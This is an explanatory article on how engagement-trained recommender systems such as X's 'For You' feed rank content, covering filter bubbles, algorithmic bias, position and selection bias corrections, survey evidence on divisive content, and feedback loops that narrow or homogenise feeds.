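# Recommendation Ranking: Filter Bubbles and Bias Learned from Engagement Data

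## How a feed is ranked and what people fear from it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as social network posts, videos, products in a shop or vacancies on a job board. A large platform holds far more items than anyone could look through, so a ranking model scores each candidate item and the system puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. The model learns from an interaction log, which records what the service showed to each user and how they reacted. These reactions (clicks, likes, replies, shares, viewing time) are called engagement.

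People fear that a feed may narrow what they see by repeatedly choosing more of what they have already clicked on. They also fear that a model trained on past clicks may reproduce any prejudice in them, for instance by showing well-paid vacancies to men more often than to equally qualified women. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) explain in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the European Union's Digital Services Act names the design of recommender systems as a factor in risks to fundamental rights and civic discourse. The Act requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce those risks.

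Both fears concern a fairly simple kind of ranking system. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its version.

### One request for a feed

The default page in the X app is a feed called "For You", which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't. X released new code for the feed in January 2026 and a fuller version on 15 May. X (2026) describes in the accompanying documentation what happens each time someone opens the page.

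The system first fetches the user's recent engagement history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts from two places. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from followed accounts. To find posts from the rest of the platform, the system runs a similarity search. One neural network turns the user and their history into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a second network turns every post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the largest totals. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of a later version of the code, puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts.

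Filters then remove duplicates, posts past an age limit, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, paywalled posts the user cannot open, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts with muted keywords.

The surviving posts go to the ranking model, Phoenix. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI had released openly. Phoenix takes in the user's engagement history and a candidate post, and estimates the probability that the user will take each of the fifteen actions listed in the documentation. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching the video, lingering on the post or following its author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

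A separate step turns the probabilities into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Signs of interest have positive weights and signs of dislike have negative ones. In an example with invented weights and probabilities, a like has weight 1, a reply 10 and a report −100, and either a friend's holiday photo or a stranger's angry remark about an election will go at the top of the page.

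| Action | Weight (invented) | Photograph: probability | Photograph: weight × probability | Angry remark: probability | Angry remark: weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Report | −100 | 0.0001 | −0.01 | 0.001 | −0.10 |
| Score | | | 0.29 | | 0.55 |

The angry remark ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph and ten times as likely to report the remark. If the company lowers the weight of a reply from 10 to 3 and changes nothing else, the photograph scores 0.22 and the remark 0.13, so the order flips. The company's decision to count replies for less reverses the ranking without any change in the model's predictions about this user.

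After computing the sum, the system corrects the scores in two ways. It lowers the score of each further post by the same author, so that a prolific account cannot fill the page. It also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it multiplies them by 0.75, which is also the default that Bekavac and Mayer found in X's older code. With the original weights, the stranger's remark would fall from 0.55 to 0.41 and still come first. The system then sorts the posts, takes the top of the list, and makes a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts. According to the blog post, it selects 50 posts and shows 35, so that it has extras to replace any that the last check removes.

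Phoenix scores each candidate post against the user's history and never against the other candidates. X built it this way so that a post's score would not depend on which other posts were in the batch, which lets the system store and reuse scores. But ten near-identical posts can then all score highly, so variety has to come from the pool of candidates or from corrections after scoring.

### What X published and what it held back

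The January release omitted the weights, which X said it had excluded "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It also lacked a trained model and any information about the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release gave a pretence of transparency and that nobody could really use it to audit the system. In May, X added a trained model that outsiders can run, but it is a miniature version with two layers.

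X published the missing weights in August 2026. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of how X's scoring affects the spread of false posts, compares them with the 2023 weights, which were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The reply weight is now 5.0, and the score is still a weighted sum. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said the August release would let people judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". X also began testing a tool that shows users any labels limiting the visibility of their posts.

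*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, and that the formula contains no count of reports or likes received. The claim that one report cancels out 468 likes, which spread soon after the weights were published, is therefore a misreading. It came from comparing the report weight of −234 with the like weight of 0.5. Reports are very rare, so their predicted probability is tiny, and without a huge weight the term would make no difference to the score.

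Published weights also go out of date. Platforms tweak them frequently, according to *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 release. On 20 October 2026 Tom's Guide reported that Musk had just announced two more changes to the ranking. Bekavac and Mayer raise the more basic problem that outsiders cannot confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs. They traced each decision backwards from the finished feed through the about 615,000 lines of X's older repository, as updated in September 2025. At 13 points they could go no further because they reached a model, list or setting that X had not released. All 30 ranking weights in that version were set to zero, as placeholders for values that X set elsewhere.

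### How bias moves from the code into the model

The same audit illustrates why published code has become less informative. In 2023 X's code favoured people who paid for a blue checkmark by multiplying the scores of their posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. Anyone could find those lines and object to them. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found the multipliers gone or left in code that no longer ran. The checkmark had become an input to the ranking model instead, and readers of the code cannot tell how much influence it has, if any.

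The 2023 model predicted engagement from several thousand features describing the user, the author, the post and past engagement. For the 2026 system, X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", leaving the transformer to infer relevance from the engagement history. This removes many places where an engineer could have written in a preference, but it doesn't remove preferences in the data. If people on the platform reply more readily to insults than to explanations, an accurate model will predict more replies to insults, and the weighted sum will rank the insults higher. If users tend to skip posts by some group of authors for no good reason, an accurate model will predict that as well. Better training makes this worse, if anything, because the model is trained to match the behaviour in the log. Its later training data also include reactions to feeds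 it ranked.

Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist in Hamburg, made the political version of this argument in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. He argues that populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions through outrage, and that the model has learned this pattern, so Musk no longer needs programmers to write a slant into the code. The mechanism is plausible, but the code cannot show whether X's model behaves this way, because two models with identical code and different training data can rank the same posts in opposite orders.

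Some human choices remain visible, such as the weights and the discount for posts from strangers. So a skewed feed might come from the learned predictions, from the settings a company chose by hand, or from both, and the remedy depends on the cause.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and algorithmic bias

The best-known name for the fear of narrowing comes from *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 book by the American internet activist Eli Pariser. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content that results from a system personalising what a user sees. In *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of computational research, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) say it develops over time, with the range of viewpoints shrinking as personalisation continues. They also stress that it concerns exposure, meaning what the system shows someone, as distinct from what the person likes or clicks.

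"Echo chamber" is the older term in this debate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein did much to establish it, starting with the 2001 book *Republic.com*, which warned that people would use the internet to hear only from those they already agreed with. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whether through their own choices or a system's. A private chat group of like-minded friends can be one, even though no model ranks its messages. Researchers have never agreed on one definition. Wang and colleagues cite a review that traces much of the dispute over whether echo chambers exist to differences in what researchers measured. Some looked at who is connected to whom, others at what users saw, and others at what users believed, and these measures can give different results.

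The second fear is algorithmic bias, an idea older than social feeds. *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) distinguished prejudice that a system takes over from society from bias that arises from technical decisions or from the way people come to use the system. Here the term means that a model systematically treats groups of people differently in ways that their merits or wishes do not justify. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a difference is justified. If a job board shows more nursing vacancies to women, that could reflect what those women are looking for or what employers and earlier versions of the site assumed about them, and the difference in treatment would look the same in both cases.

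### Three questions and the evidence for them

Arguments about feeds tend to conflate three questions: whether a person sees a narrow range of content, whether the ranking caused this, and whether it changes the person.

When someone's feed consists almost entirely of left-leaning posts, counting the posts can show that their exposure is narrow, but not that the ranking caused it. If they follow only left-leaning accounts, a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first, without a ranking model) would be just as one-sided, and a ranking model that adds posts from strangers might even widen their exposure. Even if the ranking did cause the narrowness, it may not have changed their opinions, since they may have held the same ones for twenty years and scroll past most of the politics. Whether exposure is narrow, whether ranking caused it, and whether it changed anyone's opinions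 are separate questions, and each needs its own kind of study.

An A/B test is an experiment on a live service that assigns users at random to different versions, such as a ranked feed and a chronological one. Because the assignment is random, any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from the version. A/B tests are therefore the strongest evidence on what ranking causes, and on whether it changes people if the researchers also survey them. Usually only the platform can run one, although outside researchers have run a randomised experiment on X's users. An A/B test changes the feeds of a limited group for a limited time, so it cannot show what would happen if everyone's feed changed for years and the people who write posts adapted to it.

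Audits test a system from outside by examining its outputs. Auditors may set up scripted automated accounts, collect data from volunteers, or buy advertisements and see who receives them. Volunteers' data can show how narrow real people's exposure is, and automated accounts can show how a system responds when two users differ only in what they clicked. But automated accounts may receive very different content from what ordinary people see, because people don't click the way scripts do. Bekavac and Mayer also note that these audits show how a system behaves but not why. Auditors rarely read the source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies in which only one had inspected source code, and that study did not concern a recommender system.

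In a simulation, the researcher writes rules for how artificial users choose and how their tastes shift, attaches a recommender, and runs the model for as many rounds as needed. This is the easiest way to study slow effects, and sometimes the only one. Wang and colleagues report simulations in which algorithmic selection, together with users' own preference for agreeable content, splits public discussion into separate ideological tunnels. This shows that such a split could happen under the assumed rules, but the same recommender may produce no tunnels under a different rule for how easily users grow bored.

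## What engagement logs record, what they miss and how platforms correct them

An interaction log records a person's reactions only to the small set of items that an earlier version of the system chose and ranked. People click more on whatever is at the top, and some of their clicks and replies express annoyance. Engineers have reasonably good statistical corrections for which items the system showed and where it placed them. They are much less able to correct for what a reaction meant, because they can't tell from clicks alone whether the person was glad to have clicked.

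### The items missing from the log

If a video site has never shown a user a cello recital, its log looks the same whether the user would have loved or hated one. This matters both when engineers train a model and when they test it. They usually test a new model by hiding part of the log and checking whether the model gives high ranks to the items users clicked in that part. But most of those clicks were on items the old system chose to show. As Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) point out in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, this test rewards a new model for mimicking the old one. If the old system favoured popular items, a new model that does the same will look better than it is.

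A few heavily shown items can decide which model looks better. Jadidinejad and colleagues compared many models on four datasets and found that a pattern visible in most of the data could vanish or reverse once they added the reactions to those few items. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. To correct for it, they grouped the recorded reactions by how likely the old system had been to show the item, then compared models within each group. Two of the datasets included reactions to randomly chosen items, which allow something close to a fair test. The grouping method matched the fair test's ranking of the models 14% better than the usual method on one dataset and 40% better on the other.

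*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues at Google, 2018) illustrates the effect on training with a toy simulation. (REINFORCE is a standard algorithm for learning from rewards.) There are ten items, worth 1 to 10 points to the user. The old recommender shows the worst items most often. Out of every 55 recommendations, the 1-point item appears ten times and the 10-point item once. A new model trained on this log without correction recommends each item in proportion to its worth multiplied by how often the old system showed it. That product is 10 for both the best and the worst item, so each gets about 4.5% of recommendations, while the items worth 5 and 6 points get almost 14% each. The ranking is poor even though the log records every reaction accurately, because the model also learns from how often the old system showed each item.

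### Position and the chance of being seen

Order distorts the log as well. Eye-tracking studies of search engines show that people are more likely to look at results near the top of the page, so those results collect more clicks whatever their quality. This is position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, handle it with a simple account of how a click comes about, known as the examination model:

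P(click) = P(seen at this position) × P(wanted if seen)

The model assumes that the chance that a user sees an item depends only on its position, and that the chance that the user wants it depends only on the item and the user. Suppose 90% of users see item A, near the top of a page, and 30% see item B, further down.

| Item | Chance of being seen | Clicks per 100 showings | Clicks ÷ chance of being seen |
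|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 18 | 20 |
| B | 0.3 | 12 | 40 |

Of every 100 users, about 90 saw item A and 18 clicked it, a click rate of 20% among those who saw it. Only about 30 saw item B, but 12 clicked it, a rate of 40%. A model trained on raw click counts would wrongly rank A above B, even though users who saw B were twice as likely to click it.

The last column of the table shows the correction, which uses inverse-propensity weighting, a method statisticians had long used in observational studies. The propensity is the chance that a reaction gets into the record. Engineers give each click a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, so a click on A counts as 1.11 clicks and a click on B as 3.33. This gives the right answer on average because a position that only 30% of users see gets 30% of the clicks it would get if everyone saw it, and each of those clicks counts 3.33 times.

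The method uses only clicks, which is convenient because the log rarely shows whether someone who didn't click an item passed over it or never noticed it. The method also tolerates some mistaken clicks. Joachims and colleagues prove that, given enough data, these mistakes don't change which ranking comes out best, provided that people are more likely to click a relevant result they see than an irrelevant one. The proof assumes that mistakes are equally common at every position. But people may also think the top result is better because it is at the top, which researchers call trust bias, and an engineer who expects this has to model it separately.

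A platform can estimate the 90% and the 30% in the formula by swapping items for a small random share of visits. If A moves down to B's position, the people who see it should want it as often as before, so its clicks should fall from 18 per 100 to 6. This would show that people see the lower position a third as often as the upper one. The correction requires only this ratio, because multiplying every propensity by the same number leaves the order of the items unchanged. Joachims and colleagues ran this experiment for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with a random one from the first 21. They estimated that users were about 12% as likely to look at a result in the least visible positions as at one in the top position.

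### Rare clicks with enormous weights

The estimates are least reliable for items that few people see. If 20% of people would want an item but only 1% look at its position, 1,000 showings should produce two clicks. Each click counts 100 times, so the estimate is the correct 20%. One click instead of two, which would not be unusual, would lower the estimate to 10%, and five clicks would raise it to 50%. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but an engineer has only one log, where a few accidental clicks on obscure items can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. This variance problem gets worse the more the new ranking differs from the old.

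Engineers usually cap the weights so that no click counts more than, say, 20 times. This makes the estimates steadier but lets some of the old bias back in. When Joachims and colleagues simulated clicks on a set of web searches that experts had rated by hand, the uncorrected method did better than the corrected one when there was little data. With more data, the uncorrected method hardly improved, because the extra clicks had the same bias. The corrected one kept improving and approached the quality of a ranking trained directly on the experts' ratings. Overestimating how visible the low positions were did little harm, but underestimating it could do a lot, because each click's weight is calculated by dividing by its estimated visibility.

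Weighting cannot help an item that had no chance of being seen. The cello recital will remain unseen unless the system sometimes shows items whose appeal is uncertain, which engineers call exploration.

### Live tests at a search engine and at YouTube

Joachims and colleagues also tested their method on real users of the article search engine. They trained two rankings on 21 days of clicks, one with the correction and one without. They then compared rankings by interleaving, which means merging the results of two rankings into one list and counting the clicks on each ranking's results. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranking, the corrected one got more clicks in 87 searches and fewer in 48, with 83 ties. Against the ranking trained on raw clicks, it got more in 95 and fewer in 60, with 102 ties. The corrected ranking did clearly better in both comparisons, but they covered a few hundred searches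 on one specialised site, where people arrive knowing roughly what they want.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes another approach, a YouTube ranking model with an extra component for position bias. Its main network predicts a reaction from the user, the video and the context. A second, much smaller network receives inputs such as the position where the old system had placed the video, and its output is added to the main prediction. The combined prediction is trained to match the recorded clicks, so the small network can account for the effect of position and the main one can estimate the reaction to the video itself. A simpler, common version gives the model the position as an ordinary input during training, then sets it to first place for every candidate when ranking new items.

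The engineers preferred this to inverse-propensity weighting because user behaviour and the popularity of videos can change a lot from day to day, according to the paper's text in Southbridge Research's *Trying to understand this paper*. The small network keeps learning along with the main one, and the engineers don't have to show users randomly reordered pages to measure propensities. Without random reordering, though, the training data give the two networks little help in distinguishing a good position from a good video, because a site that ranks well nearly always puts the best videos at the top. Kumthekar and colleagues report that their techniques, including this one, substantially improved recommendation quality.

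The same kind of weighting can also correct for the old system's choice of items. This is the "off-policy correction" in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper. A policy is a rule that gives each item some chance of being recommended, and learning is off-policy when the data come from a different policy than the one in training. Each recorded reaction gets this weight:

weight = chance that the new model would recommend the video ÷ chance that the old system recommended it

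If the new model would recommend a video to a user 6% of the time and the old system did so 2% of the time, the user's reaction counts three times as much in training, and if the percentages are reversed, it counts a third as much. In the ten-item simulation, the model trained this way learned to choose the best item every time, despite the backwards log.

On the real site, there was no record of the probability with which each past recommendation had been chosen, because many recommenders fed YouTube's pages and some involved no randomness. Chen and colleagues therefore trained part of their network to estimate these probabilities, and capped the weights at about 20. They ran A/B tests on one of the site's candidate generators, the components that collect videos for the ranking model to score. The share of nominations that went to videos outside the most-nominated group nearly tripled. Total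 viewing time did not change measurably, and the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. That is a generous reading, because more videos in the same time means less time per video, and people may have started more videos because they abandoned more. The near-tripling is relevant to concerns about narrow feeds, but it applies only to nominations, and a separate ranking model still decided which nominated videos appeared on the page.

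A second version of the correction took account of the fact that YouTube shows a whole page of videos. The plain correction tends to put everything on a single favourite. In another simulation, with one item worth 10 points, one worth 9 and eight worth 1, it gave almost all its recommendations to the first and lost sight of the second. The page version multiplies the weight by

K × (1 − p)^(K − 1)

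where K is the number of slots and p is the chance the new model already gives the video. With 16 slots, a video at 1% has its weight multiplied by almost 14, while for a video at 30% the factor is about 0.08. So training pushes a promising video up until it is likely to appear somewhere on the page, and then largely leaves it alone, which makes room for others. In the live test this raised viewing time by 0.85% over the plain correction, with 0.16% fewer videos viewed. The cap mattered too. When the engineers raised it from about 20 to about 150, viewing time fell by 0.52%, which is the variance problem showing up in the behaviour of real users. Each of these figures comes from a comparison with whatever version was running at the time, so they can't be added up.

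Recent work still uses these methods and runs into the same difficulties. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Russian company VK, apply the correction to whole listening sessions. Each track affects what the listener hears and does next, so the weights for successive tracks are multiplied, and five weights of 3 give 243. To limit the variance, the researchers experiment with how many of these weights to keep. Their model had a higher estimated reward per session than models trained only to predict the next track, but the estimates come from recorded data and a second model that simulates listeners' reactions. They also say that OneRec and OxygenREC, two live systems that learn from their own recommendations, in effect learn to agree with the platform's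 ranking model rather than pursue long-term reward. Ben London and colleagues at Amazon use off-policy methods for testing. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* estimates from past logs how a new candidate generator would affect the final recommendations.

### Engagement and what people say they want

All of these methods estimate how people would have reacted if the system had shown them something else, or shown the same item in a different position. Even with a perfect correction, a furious reply would still count as a success. To find out how often people's engagement differs from what they want, researchers have to ask them.

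*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared ranked and chronological tweets on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them. At the same moment, they fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet they said, among other things, how angry the author seemed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological set serves as a baseline for what people had chosen by following accounts.

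The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings vary. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75, which is large for this kind of research: 62% of the ranked tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones. People also felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

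Across all subjects, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so these ratings don't show that users dislike ranked feeds in general. The mismatch was in politics, where the algorithm picked tweets that people reacted to but, when asked, said they would rather not see.

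Milli and colleagues then simulated ranking by stated preference. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. The result was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking. But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement ranking. The engagement ranking had also shown people more from their opponents than the chronological set did, 16% of political tweets against 11%. Ranking by stated preference might therefore make feeds calmer but strengthen echo chambers. Earlier research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues cite, found the reverse for groups defined by race or religion, where people's stated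 preferences favoured their own group less than their quick clicks did.

The echo chamber result needs some caution because the pool held only twenty tweets. The algorithm had picked about half of them for expected engagement, so a reader who would welcome a civil post from the other side may not have had one to choose. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the simulated feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study captured single moments under a ranking model that X has since replaced.

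Some platforms already ask users such questions. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large content-ranking platforms agreed that many platforms train models to predict how users would answer surveys about individual posts, and use those predictions in the ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back. Engagement still dominates the ranking, partly because platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes the answers harder to predict accurately. Survey answers also have their own bias, since people may say they want what they think they ought to want.

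### Values, replies and party on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 active X users in the United States what they care about in life, using a standard list of 19 values that includes tradition, caring and hedonism. The sample was matched to quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The team collected the participants' feeds in September and October 2024, and a language model trained on human judgments labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers then measured which values made posts from accounts the participants followed more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

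They compared each person's own order of values with the order found in the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were the same, −1 that one was the reverse of the other, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Participants' values compared with those in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that the ranking amplifies | −0.23 | −0.04 |
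| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People of both parties follow accounts that broadly share their values. Among posts from those accounts, the ranking favoured the ones that fit their values less well, with an overall correlation of −0.15. It boosted posts about following rules, the security of society and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The correlations are modest, and a repeat of the study gave −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The difference between the parties therefore appears reliable, but the ranking may be roughly neutral for Republicans.

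The rows on behaviour suggest a reason. Likes and reposts fit people's values quite well, but replies don't, probably because people also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like in 2023 and ten times as heavily in August 2026. A rare kind of engagement with a large weight would be enough to tilt the ranking. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* summarises the study as showing that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the table doesn't support this for likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies.

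Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats on X see more posts that clash with their values and argue with them, so X shows them more such posts. The evidence for this step is thin because it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If replies were 6.8% of those, there were only about 65. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The party gap could also have other causes. Posts that do well across the platform tend to express values closer to those of Republicans, and Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

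Some support for the role of replies came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who had access to the numbers but also a reason to present them well. Responding to the article, Bier said that the model's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that X knew angry replies were bringing users more of it. Bier said X had since boosted the reply prediction 15-fold when the post came from a friend, so that arguments with strangers counted for less by comparison, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

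## The feedback loop between a model and its training data

A ranking model selects the items people see, and engineers later retrain it on people's reactions to those items, which creates a feedback loop. A chance click distorts the log of reactions and then the model trained on it. The distortion then carries into the next log, which records reactions to the items that model selected.

### Two topics that a user likes equally

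Suppose someone likes cooking and astronomy videos equally and clicks on half of the videos they see on either topic. A site has shown them ten of each. By luck, they clicked six of the cooking videos and five of the astronomy ones. From now on the site has one slot to fill at a time, and it always picks the topic with more past clicks. On average, the log then develops like this:

| Videos shown since then | Clicks on cooking | Clicks on astronomy | Cooking's share of clicks |
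|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| 100 | 56 | 5 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 506 | 5 | 99% |

An engineer who read only the last row would conclude that this person hardly cares about astronomy, although their interest hasn't changed since the first day. One extra click produced this result, and if that click had been on astronomy, the site would now show only astronomy.

Comparing click rates instead of click counts would help here, because the site would switch to astronomy whenever the rate for cooking fell below 50%. It wouldn't help if the user had clicked only two of the first ten astronomy videos. Astronomy's logged click rate would then be 20%, while the rate for cooking would settle near 50%. The site would never show astronomy again, so its rate would stay at 20%.

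### Narrower feeds and more similar feeds

The feedback loop's effect on a whole site depends on whether the site counts each person's clicks separately or adds them all together. Suppose 1,000 people like cooking and astronomy equally. If the site counts their clicks separately, about half of them will end up seeing only cooking and the rest only astronomy. Each person sees less variety, but the site as a whole still shows about as much astronomy as cooking. If the site adds the clicks together, all 1,000 people end up with the same topic. Researchers therefore measure the variety in each person's feed separately from the similarity between different people's feeds.

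Most real models do some of both, since they guess what a person likes partly from people with similar histories. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives an example with two film fans, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. If the system first recommends drama to both, both rate it highly, so it recommends more drama. It never collects the horror and science fiction ratings that would distinguish them, so it treats them as having the same taste.

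Popularity bias grows in the same way. A post that gets a few early likes ranks higher, so more people see it, and it collects more likes than an equally good post that got few likes in its first hour. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe this as a rich-get-richer process that makes it hard for new creators to find an audience. It also gives people a reason to buy fake early clicks.

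De Pasquale and colleagues point out that more accurate predictions would not even out attention, because a ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in exposure. If one video has a 10.1% chance of a click and another has a 10.0% chance, the first goes on top. If 90% of users see the top slot and 30% see the lower one, the first video gets three times the audience, although its chance of a click is only 1% higher in relative terms.

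### When clicks change what people like

So far the user's tastes have stayed the same and only the log has gone wrong. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical study from DeepMind, ask what happens if recommendations also change tastes. They describe a user's interest in an item by a number, and turn it into a chance of clicking:

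P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−interest))

An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, 1 gives 73% and −1 gives 27%. Each click raises the user's interest in the item by a small step, and each showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. An item at 1 therefore tends to rise, since 100 showings produce roughly 73 steps up and 27 down, while an item at −1 tends to sink.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest degenerate when it drifts arbitrarily far from where it began. In weak degeneracy, it eventually passes any given distance but may come back in between. In strong degeneracy, it moves toward extreme liking or extreme dislike and does not return.

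Weak degeneracy requires only, roughly, that there be some level of interest above which showing the item always has a chance of raising interest, and below which showing it always has a chance of lowering interest. If interest goes up one step when a fair coin lands heads and down one when it lands tails, it meets this condition and will eventually pass any limit, even though nothing reinforces it. Weak degeneracy is therefore little evidence that recommendations are doing harm. Strong degeneracy also requires that steps have a maximum size and that, once interest is far enough from the middle, the average step moves it further out by at least some fixed amount. The click rule above meets these conditions. Both theorems assume that the system never stops showing the item.

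If interests behave this way, the system can only change how fast they drift. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who was shown five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. One recommender had perfect information about the user's current interests and always showed the five items that interested the user most. This accurate, greedy model is roughly what engineers aim for, and it pushed interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn from clicks or chose at random. It shows the items the user is most likely to click, the clicks raise the user's interest, and the higher interest keeps those items on the page.

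The only recommender that caused faster drift had perfect information about the size of each item's steps and always showed the items for which clicks raised interest most. In this model, that strategy also collects the most clicks in the long run, so a company that optimised perfectly for long-term engagement would cause the fastest drift without anyone intending it.

Adding a little random noise to the greedy model's scores made the drift faster. Without noise, the model keeps showing the items that ranked highest at the start, and interest in some of those may change slowly. With a little noise, it also shows other items. Once an item for which interest changes in large steps has had a few lucky showings, it rises to the top and stays there. With a lot of noise, the drift slowed again because the choice of items became closer to random. Even a recommender that chose entirely at random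 moved interests outward, though much more slowly.

A system with a fixed catalogue must keep showing at least one item indefinitely. If new items arrive quickly enough, it can limit how often a user sees each one, so no interest has time to become extreme. This only works if the system shows the new items. In the simulations, the two recommenders with perfect information kept pushing interests to extremes no matter how quickly new items arrived.

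All of this depends on clicks making people more interested. Jiang and colleagues also consider a simpler version in which each showing changes interest by a fixed proportion. If interest starts at 1 and grows by 10% with each showing, it reaches 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. With the same recommender, if interest shrinks by 10% each time, as it might for a user who gets bored, it falls to 0.35 after ten showings and to almost nothing after fifty. Real people's interest probably grows for some items and shrinks for others. The study contains no data on which is more common, and the researchers note that interest is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly.

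### Convergence without any change in taste

People's behaviour can also become more alike while their tastes stay fixed. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) shows this in simulated communities of 100 users. Ten new items arrive in each round, and every user chooses one based on how much they expect to enjoy it and how high it ranks. A user will choose the item in tenth place over the one in first only if it looks about six times as appealing.

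The researchers compared several common recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one matched item descriptions to users, one followed the choices of a user's friends, and one used matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item with a short list of numbers learned from past behaviour. For pairs of similar users, they measured overlap, which is the number of items both had taken divided by the number either had taken. Similar users should overlap somewhat, so the baseline was the overlap the same users would have with ideal recommendations.

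When the researchers trained each recommender only once, overlap rose slightly above the baseline and then fell back. When they retrained the recommenders every round, overlap kept rising for all but the one that chose at random, with no matching gain in how much users enjoyed their items. Users paired at random also became more alike, most of all under the popularity ranking and least under the recommender that used item descriptions.

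Some users lost more than others, and those who got less enjoyment than ideal recommendations would have given them generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes suffer because a short list of numbers represents them poorly. Matrix factorisation and the recommender based on descriptions made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

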